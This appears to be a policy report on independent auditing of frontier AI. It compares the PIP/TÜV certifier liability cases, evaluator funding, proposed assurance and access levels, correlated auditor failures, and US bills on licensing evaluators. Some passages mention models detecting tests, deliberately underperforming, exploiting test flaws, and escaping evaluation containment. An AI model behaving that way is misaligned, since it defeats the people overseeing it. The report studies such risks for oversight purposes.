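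Meanwhile, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, was suing TÜV for €40,000 in the German courts. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine when a patient could claim damages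 from one. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that this returned the question of direct liability to the national courts.

The national courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for TÜV in June 2017. In October 2018, France's Cour de cassation annulled the 2015 judgment clearing TÜV and ordered a new hearing in Paris.

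In early 2021 the appeal court in Versailles ruled in TÜV's favour. Within weeks the court in Aix-en-Provence, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, ruled against it in a separate group of cases. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 to each plaintiff, which would come to about €40 million. In May 2021 the Paris court also held TÜV liable, but only partly, and rejected many of the claims.

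On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and that its French sister company, which had carried out audits for it, was also at fault. However, it annulled the order to pay. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing gel at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent this part of the case to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that either side could appeal again after the Lyon judgment.

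In January 2024, Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal* (2024) reported that a court had ordered TÜV to pay 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, an average of more than €16,500 each. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, cites two further rulings on certifiers by the Cour de cassation, from January and June 2024. The test it describes is much like the one in the PIP case: whether the circumstances could have enabled the certifier to detect the defect.

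### Whether a deceived certifier can be at fault

TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it along with everyone else, and the criminal courts agreed, convicting Mas and other managers of defrauding both TÜV and the women. TÜV also points to more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and to courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain that dismissed similar claims. After the 2018 ruling, it told AFP that the fraud was "undetectable" (*German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial*, 2018).

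TÜV also argued to the Cour de cassation that nothing about the implants themselves had looked wrong. It said the cumulative rupture rate was around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers' rates, and rose only in late 2009. It added that checking the gel purchases would have been complicated. PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to work out how much NuSil gel each year's production needed, then allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that only a warning sign could justify that effort.

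The French courts replied that the warning sign was in records TÜV's auditors had already inspected. The auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had reviewed PIP's purchasing department at the audits from November 2004 onwards. A year with no gel purchases and about 20,000 implants was an obvious anomaly that should have prompted an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

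The French reasoning seems more convincing. A certifier can be the victim of a fraud and still be negligent in failing to notice it. TÜV's point about stock and cancelled orders would be a good explanation for somewhat low purchases, but it is a poor one for a year without any. PIP's deception explains why TÜV never saw the unauthorised gel, but not why it missed the purchase figures, which were genuine.

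However, the EU ruling gives notified bodies an incentive to check less. A notified body has to act on warning signs but has no general duty to look for them, so one that never checks the purchase ledger is harder to blame than one that checks it and misses a problem. TÜV's auditors faced liability partly because they had done a check that the EU court did not generally require. If courts applied the same rule to AI, an embedded evaluator with access to a developer's internal records would face more legal risk than one who only sent prompts to the model.

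### Paying for AI evaluation

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They cite evidence that this creates bias in credit ratings, where some agencies charge the company they rate and others charge investors. When researchers compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind, the ratings differed more where the agency paid by the rated company seemed to have more business at stake.

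AI auditing has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor.

The most detailed alternative is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), which proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each would contribute perhaps 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

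This plan includes two of the Gujarat changes, independent selection and pay from a pool, but lacks systematic re-checks and a reward for accuracy. This omission is serious because Duflo and colleagues doubted that better pay would do much without monitoring. Gujarat's audit rules already included rotation, and auditors there misreported anyway. The fund would also be voluntary, at least at first, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop contributing.

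Koivula and Tlaie take the first TÜV as their model. German business owners founded it to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The model has no doubt prevented many accidents, but PIP's certifier, which belonged to the same tradition, failed to notice the missing gel despite its long history.

Some AI evaluators, such as METR and the AI Security Institute, already avoid payment from developers. This removes the financial pressure on evaluators, but developers still choose who evaluates them, whereas plants in the Gujarat experiment could not choose their auditors.

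Random assignment would be harder in AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. A fund choosing evaluators to test frontier models' hacking or biological abilities might have only a few qualified candidates, some with ties to the developer. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits of this kind, which would suit AI better than randomly choosing a new evaluator for every model.

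How much auditors are paid may matter as much as who pays them. When Gujarat's auditors charged less than it cost to take measurements, that was a sign they were not taking them. In AI, the equivalent warning sign would be a fee or deadline that leaves no time to read transcripts. Irregular's short deadlines look like an example, although its incidents did not involve false reporting.

Better audits also help only if someone acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and only the plants at risk of this reduced their pollution. A frontier developer that receives a bad report mostly risks embarrassment, so even an honest evaluator might change little.

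### Checking an AI result a second time

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because auditors and colleges used the same standard procedures, so both sides could treat the re-check as the true reading, which the accuracy bonus required. For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the re-check, divided it by the standard deviation of the re-checks, and averaged the results into a score. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

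Many AI evaluations have no such reference. Scores can change a great deal with how much text a model may use, or with whether reviewers count successes that exploited flaws in a test, so two honest, careful evaluators could disagree widely. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to copy one another's methods, including the mistakes.

But re-checks could still catch results that understate what a model can do. A test of dangerous capability gives only a lower bound, so if one evaluator reports that a model can't complete an attack and a second gets the same model to do it under the same conditions, the first result was too low. A fund could reward evaluators for finding capabilities that others missed. Re-checks would not catch exaggerated results, but those are a smaller worry when the developer is paying for the evaluation.

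Other parts of an evaluation are as easy to measure again as smoke from a chimney. A second evaluator can check whether the test machine could reach the internet, whether the transcripts support the reported score, and whether the model tested was the one later released. Rechecking is in one way easier for AI than for pollution, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a plant's emissions change from day to day. These checks would make it risky for an evaluator to skip the work, though they would not settle how dangerous a model is.

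The PIP case suggests another check, which is to compare two sets of records that ought to agree. An auditor could compare an AI developer's logs of computing use with the training runs it has declared. A large amount of unexplained computing would be a reason to ask more questions, as the missing gel should have been at PIP. This works best with records that the company has no particular reason to falsify.

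Surprise visits would also help to check a developer's internal practices. They are less useful for testing a model because, unlike PIP's staff, it may detect a test without warning.

### Making an AI evaluator liable

The French rulings do not transfer directly to AI, because TÜV had a legal role that the EU's highest court said was meant to protect patients. Most evaluators of frontier models work under private agreements with developers, as Irregular did, and it is unclear whether they owe any duty to the public.

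The women sued TÜV largely because PIP was bankrupt and TÜV was not. In AI, by contrast, the developer is usually far richer than its evaluator, so a victim would normally sue the developer first. If courts did hold evaluators fully liable, one large award could close a small non-profit, and that risk might drive away the few organisations able to do the work.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practice and the protection does not leave victims without a remedy. Immunity without these conditions would have protected TÜV, even though its auditors missed a year in which the implant maker bought no approved gel.

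The French courts required TÜV to notice and follow up an obvious anomaly in records it had already reviewed, but not to detect every fraud. A similar duty could be a reasonable starting point for AI, since an evaluator could meet it without guaranteeing that a model is safe. The law or the contract would also have to specify which records evaluators must examine, because otherwise the duty would reward those who look at as little as possible.

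## Proposals to grade how much assurance an AI audit gives

How much an evaluator should examine depends on how much confidence its readers need. Two papers from January 2026 try to put this on a scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from a few weeks' testing of one system to permanent inspection of a whole company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, defines three levels of access that a developer can give an evaluator.

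### The four assurance levels

At each higher level, the auditor takes less on the company's word.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal information | Partial view of models' internals; test logs, safety documents, decision records, interviews | Full view of all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
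| Main evidence | The auditor's own tests and the company's statements | Re-runs of the company's tests, records, interviews | Continuous monitoring; accounts of computing use | Hardware checks; several separate teams; attacks on the verification tools |
| Independence | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Accredited auditor, cooling-off periods, varied income | Several accredited auditors, no payment from the company, an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement |
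| Could catch | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs |
| Could miss | Any intentional concealment | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Tampered monitoring; collusion; compromised chips | Entirely new methods of evasion |

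An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. But it would be assuming that the company was not actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled were representative. An AAL-2 audit could therefore miss a fraud like the one at the implant maker PIP.

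The two higher levels are meant to deal with deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for how the company used its computing power. If the company used far more than its declared training runs explain, it may have trained a model in secret. At AAL-4, the auditor also considers that the company may have tampered with the monitoring or the chips. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the US and China on AI safety.

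They considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice at the start of 2026, and counted METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. Three of the paper's authors work at METR. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

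METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is hard to place on this scale, and a single level would not show which conditions it met. Its length, internal records and staff interviews fit AAL-2, but METR could not test the unreleased models itself. Donors paid for the work, which meets a condition of AAL-3. AAL-2 also calls for an accredited auditor, but nobody yet accredits evaluators of frontier models, so on a strict reading no evaluator could have reached AAL-2 in 2026, however good its access.

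### Why the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still give readers a false impression of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens.

A developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may examine the best-behaved one. Even if the auditor picks the right model, the company may later run it with a new tool or a looser filter. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm inside software that chains many actions. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, easy to steal. A thief could then run the stolen copy without the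 safeguards the auditor tested.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face supports the argument. The models involved were in internal testing, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered them.

Auditors should study the company's models, software, computing hardware and governance. Governance includes who decides on a release, how staff handle incidents, and whether interviews suggest a habit of cutting corners. This broader scope can also count in a company's favour, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the company has strong controls.

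AAL-1, the recommended minimum, is mostly an audit of one system. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor at this level knowingly risks several kinds of abstraction error. A reader who sees that a company has "passed an AAL-1 audit" could easily assume that the audit covered the whole company, which is the mistake the paper warns against.

### Assurance that expires

Krywko objected that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that the auditor list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certification would automatically drop or come up for review.

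The audit schedule would depend on what the auditor is checking. Governance and safety culture change slowly and might need close review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track settings that can change at any time. New York City's bias audits, by comparison, follow a fixed one-year schedule.

This design is sensible but depends on agreement about which changes are material, which does not yet exist. Certifications will not last long if every filter adjustment cancels them. But if only a new model cancels a certification, a company can weaken its safeguards and keep its grade.

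Outsiders also have trouble noticing when a provider changes a model. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers have updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluator. An AAL-2 auditor would look for statistical signatures in a model's output to confirm that the public version is the one it tested. Brundage and colleagues concede that researchers still need to establish how reliable such methods are.

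### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. They combine these factors into three levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | "Black-box": prompts and answers, intermediate reasoning, versions without refusals or filters | "Grey-box": also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each word | "White-box": also a full view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to change them |
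| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Also tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What the evaluator can test | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Abilities that further training brings out; safeguards under targeted attack | Hidden abilities, deliberate underperformance, the company's reported results |
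| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching term in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The probabilities available at AL2 can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who also has the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

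The same figures can reveal commercial secrets, because an expert can use them to work out aspects of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers, limit what each evaluator sees, and use confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They are more cautious about AL3, which they say no outside evaluator had tried on a model with private weights.

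The last row of the table concerns the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match their levels to these terms based on their own interpretation. They warn that the code is open to interpretation and that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not guarantee compliance.

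Their evidence for AL2 is also somewhat thin. They cite developers that had offered parts of AL2 on separate occasions, but no evaluator that had all of it at once. They say AL2 allows longer evaluations than AL1, but the minimum for both is 20 business days, which the code considers appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, less than even AL1 requires.

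The two papers share two authors but define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to the model's intermediate reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. An AAL-1 auditor also gets "logits" (the raw scores used to calculate a model's probabilities), which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. A developer that advertises "grey-box access" should therefore list what it provided.

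### What a pass is worth

Better access makes a test more likely to find a problem, but the test also has to work. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous property. A valid test detects the property 70% of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. All 900 safe models pass. So do 30 of the dangerous ones, because the test misses 30%. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is therefore

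30 / (900 + 30) ≈ 3.2%.

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the evaluation environment has a flaw that makes every model pass. Of the 100 dangerous models, 30 meet a flawed environment and pass. The other 70 take a valid test, which misses 30% of them, or 21. In total, 51 dangerous models pass, and the chance becomes

51 / (900 + 51) ≈ 5.4%.

A developer might respond by hiring a second evaluator. If that evaluator uses the same environment, the 30 models that benefited from the flaw pass again. Of the 21 that slipped through a valid test, the second evaluator misses 30%, or 6.3 on average, assuming that the two evaluators' misses are otherwise independent. That leaves 36.3 dangerous models:

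36.3 / (900 + 36.3) ≈ 3.9%.

If the second evaluator instead builds its own environment, with its own 30% chance of a flaw, it passes 51% of the 51 dangerous models that reach it, or about 26:

26 / (900 + 26) ≈ 2.8%.

More evaluators in the shared environment would help less and less. The chance that a dangerous model passes all *k* of them is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3^*k*,

which never falls below 0.3. Even a hundred evaluators could not bring the final figure below about 3.2%, which a single evaluator achieves in an environment known to work. In this example, checking the environment is worth more than any number of second opinions that rely on it.

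One way to check the environment is to test a model already known to have the property. Because the flaw in this example makes everything pass, a single detection would prove that the environment works. Real flaws are often partial, so a successful check would be less conclusive. There also seems to be no good estimate of how often real environments are faulty, so the example's 30% may be far too high or too low.

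*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the same formula to model auditors that share components with the AI they audit. The paper takes the formula from reliability engineering, which has long dealt with backup systems that fail for the same reason as the main one. In one experiment the paper cites, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions still failed together much more often than expected by chance.

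There is some evidence that AI evaluators have this problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families acted as judges, and together carried only about as much information as two independent ones. If *n* judges have a correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Nine judges worth two implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation no panel, however large, is worth more than about 2.3. The judges were scoring text rather than auditing a company, so the figure may not carry over.

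Evaluators do share equipment. Irregular's customers relied on the same faulty environment, although its fault was an open connection rather than a blind test. Many AI safety groups also use the AI Security Institute's free software.

### Whether the levels cover the evaluator's equipment

The assurance levels mostly don't cover the evaluator's environment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to ensure that tests measure what they are meant to, and they recommend secure environments, but these are for protecting the company's secrets and stopping it from watching the tests. At AAL-3, auditors still assume that their monitoring works. Only AAL-4, the level furthest from being feasible, explicitly requires teams with no shared dependencies and requires attacks on the verification tools themselves.

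Charnock and colleagues grade what the developer provides, so their scale does not cover the evaluator's equipment. An evaluator could have AL3 access, spend months on the work, and still run every test in a broken environment.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness can be enough to make the result unreliable. Even a regulator's audit would get 0 if the auditor used the company's own model to read the company's unverified account.

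Under this scheme, some respectable evaluations would score poorly. For example, the AI Security Institute and METR both used Anthropic's models as tools when they assessed Anthropic or its models. Human reviewers can make up for this if they redo the important checks themselves.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, for most kinds of fault, an outside firm that relies on the audited company's own family of models finds and reports about 9% of the faults that the audited AI missed. An internal team with separate tools and tamper-proof evidence finds and reports at least 52%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they depend on assumed values, including that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause. They suggest that hiring an outside auditor is a poor substitute for using separate tools.

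The scheme also has a gap, because an evaluator can share nothing with the developer and still misconfigure its own network. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance". A better rule would require evidence at every level, including AAL-1, that the auditor checked its environment before the first test. This would be cheap and would not depend on the research that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need.

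### What a reader could check

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. The company could write a summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair.

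A reader could check some of this. If the summary named the auditor and gave the dates and kinds of access, the reader could see that three weeks of testing one model did not meet AAL-2. But the reader would have to trust that the auditor had reproduced the company's tests and spoken to the right staff. At present, auditors would in effect assign levels to their own work, because no outside body exists to confirm them.

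In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits of whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They found that an auditor's choices in implementing the checks can determine the conclusion without leaving any trace in the published numbers. When they applied six tests of diligence to their own audit, none of its results qualified as confirmed. The study was small, covering two models and five benchmarks, but it gives readers a reason to want more detail than a summary provides.

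The word "audit" is also used loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it covered did not specify the auditor's role, and about two-thirds were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

Brundage and colleagues address much of this, but most of their proposals depend on institutions that do not exist. One is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, which could inspect an audit, have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, and withdraw an auditor's credentials. In the meantime, they want independent watchdogs to publish assessments of auditors' work, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same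 evidence. They call the assurance levels "preliminary sketches" and want further policy research to define them more precisely.

They also anticipate the objection that auditors and companies will learn to satisfy the checklist and neglect the risk. They propose fixing the goals of an audit while letting the methods change and leaving room for professional judgment. That would help against box-ticking, but it makes an audit's reported level harder for readers to verify, since two auditors could do quite different work and both report AAL-2.

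### What the higher levels would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They say all of these figures carry "very high uncertainty".

The first two levels seem affordable for a leading developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation, which would pay for many AAL-2 audits.

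The estimate for the top levels looks low. At, say, $300,000 per person per year, $5 million pays for about 17 people, while AAL-4 requires unannounced inspections, constant monitoring, laboratory work on chips, and several separate teams with full access to the company. The estimate also doesn't seem to cover the company's staff time or the research needed to make the methods work. A promising method, the "zero-knowledge proof", would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but it still takes too much computing to use at this scale.

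A shortage of qualified people may limit auditing more than a shortage of money. Few experts understand both frontier models and a field such as biosecurity, and some of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. They also warn that demanding more audits than competent auditors can carry out would encourage corner-cutting.

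Some of the paper's authors would benefit from more demand for AI audits. Besides METR, they come from Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing company UL Solutions and AIUC, which sells AI insurance. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that AVERI was not trying to become the auditor itself, though it planned some pilot audits.

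The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people" and overlook the harms that affect people most. Brundage and colleagues include some everyday harms, such as emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm, but leave out broad economic disruption and the loss of human skills.

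Brundage and colleagues largely agree with the critics about protecting companies. They say that giving a developer broad immunity from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would make almost everyone worse off. Explicit levels could help prevent this, because lawmakers could see how little an AAL-1 audit covers before offering anything in return. But a company could also present its AAL-1 audit in court as proof that it had taken care, and Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court among the benefits of being audited.

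## Rules on who may evaluate AI and who checks the evaluators

The higher assurance levels require accredited auditors, who will exist only if some authority sets rules for them. In December 2026, six American companies were about to hire outside auditors under a voluntary agreement with the White House. A bill in Congress would license the organisations that check the largest developers, while a draft from Anthropic would let evaluators vouch for themselves. The EU already asks developers to use outside evaluators, with some broad exceptions.

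### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies in December. The White House published the resulting deadlines on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

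By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The Accord didn't define a qualified auditor, and the deadlines don't either. A company could apparently comply by hiring an accounting firm that has never tested a frontier model, or by counting agreements it already has, as OpenAI has done.

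The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards they will audit against are due, and those standards will be the companies' own. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The listed commitments also don't include publishing the findings.

The deadlines may still matter, because they commit Nvidia and SpaceX, at least politically, to the same steps as companies that already work with outside evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. If it does, whatever the companies have set up by January could easily become the template.

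### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The most detailed American plan for licensing evaluators is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House received the bill on July 23, 2026 and referred it to two committees, but had taken no further action by early September.

The bill applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its requirements increase with company size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but would not need a licence.

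A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and practices are good enough, which is much harder than checking whether the company follows them.

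Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant for a licence submits a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe fixes, and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The bill doesn't fully define a qualified evaluator, but it makes a particular official responsible for setting detailed criteria in regulations within 180 days of enactment.

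An IVO could see unredacted records, examine systems and talk to staff. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months.

This simultaneous delivery is probably the bill's biggest improvement on current practice, because the developer could redact only the public version. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it. Under such rules, the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment could have reached the government, though probably not the public.

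If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days and, after a fuller finding, for renewable 90-day periods. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

Less urgent failures would have weaker consequences. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. A developer that refused access or misled the government could owe up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for inadequate safeguards alone. Commerce could require some corrections through its regulations.

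The standard that IVOs would apply is also awkward, since a developer meets it if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. An evaluator can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but weighing that risk against benefits such as faster drug discovery is a political judgment, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts without either making a technical mistake.

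The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The bill also has no rule on how an evaluator must contain a model during a test, although containment failed at both Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute. Commerce could add one to its minimum requirements for assessments. The bill would make clear that an IVO may subcontract specialised testing but remains fully responsible for the assessment, which was unclear in the Irregular case.

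### Anthropic's framework, draft bill and later proposals

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarises it as a call for qualified independent evaluators, with standards, licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Under the framework, the government could block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment found an unacceptable risk. Fathom has promoted licensed verification for two years and welcomed the framework as support for its position.

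Pooled funding would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act, under which each developer hires its own IVO. OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, was less demanding. According to Fathom, it would let developers choose their own auditors, have the government set the audit method but not the required level of safety, and give officials only an advisory role over releases.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that they could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on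 the result.

As in the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But Commerce could not then suspend the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

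Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse and that Anthropic would revise the draft's limits on state law. One planned change would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

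Anthropic has some reason to worry about abuse. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already acted against one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that did lasting damage. But the risk of abuse is a reason to give courts a role rather than to drop licences. Anthropic said in June that self-assessment was not enough for developers, and it is hard to see why it would be enough for the evaluators who check them.

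The company has since distanced itself from the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task.

Amodei's own November proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, are considerably stricter. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training, which would apply earlier than the October draft's power over release and use. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to examine the model before the company came to depend on it. These are ideas for legislation, though, and the October draft shows how much a company's ideas can change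 when it turns them into legal text.

### The EU's two systems

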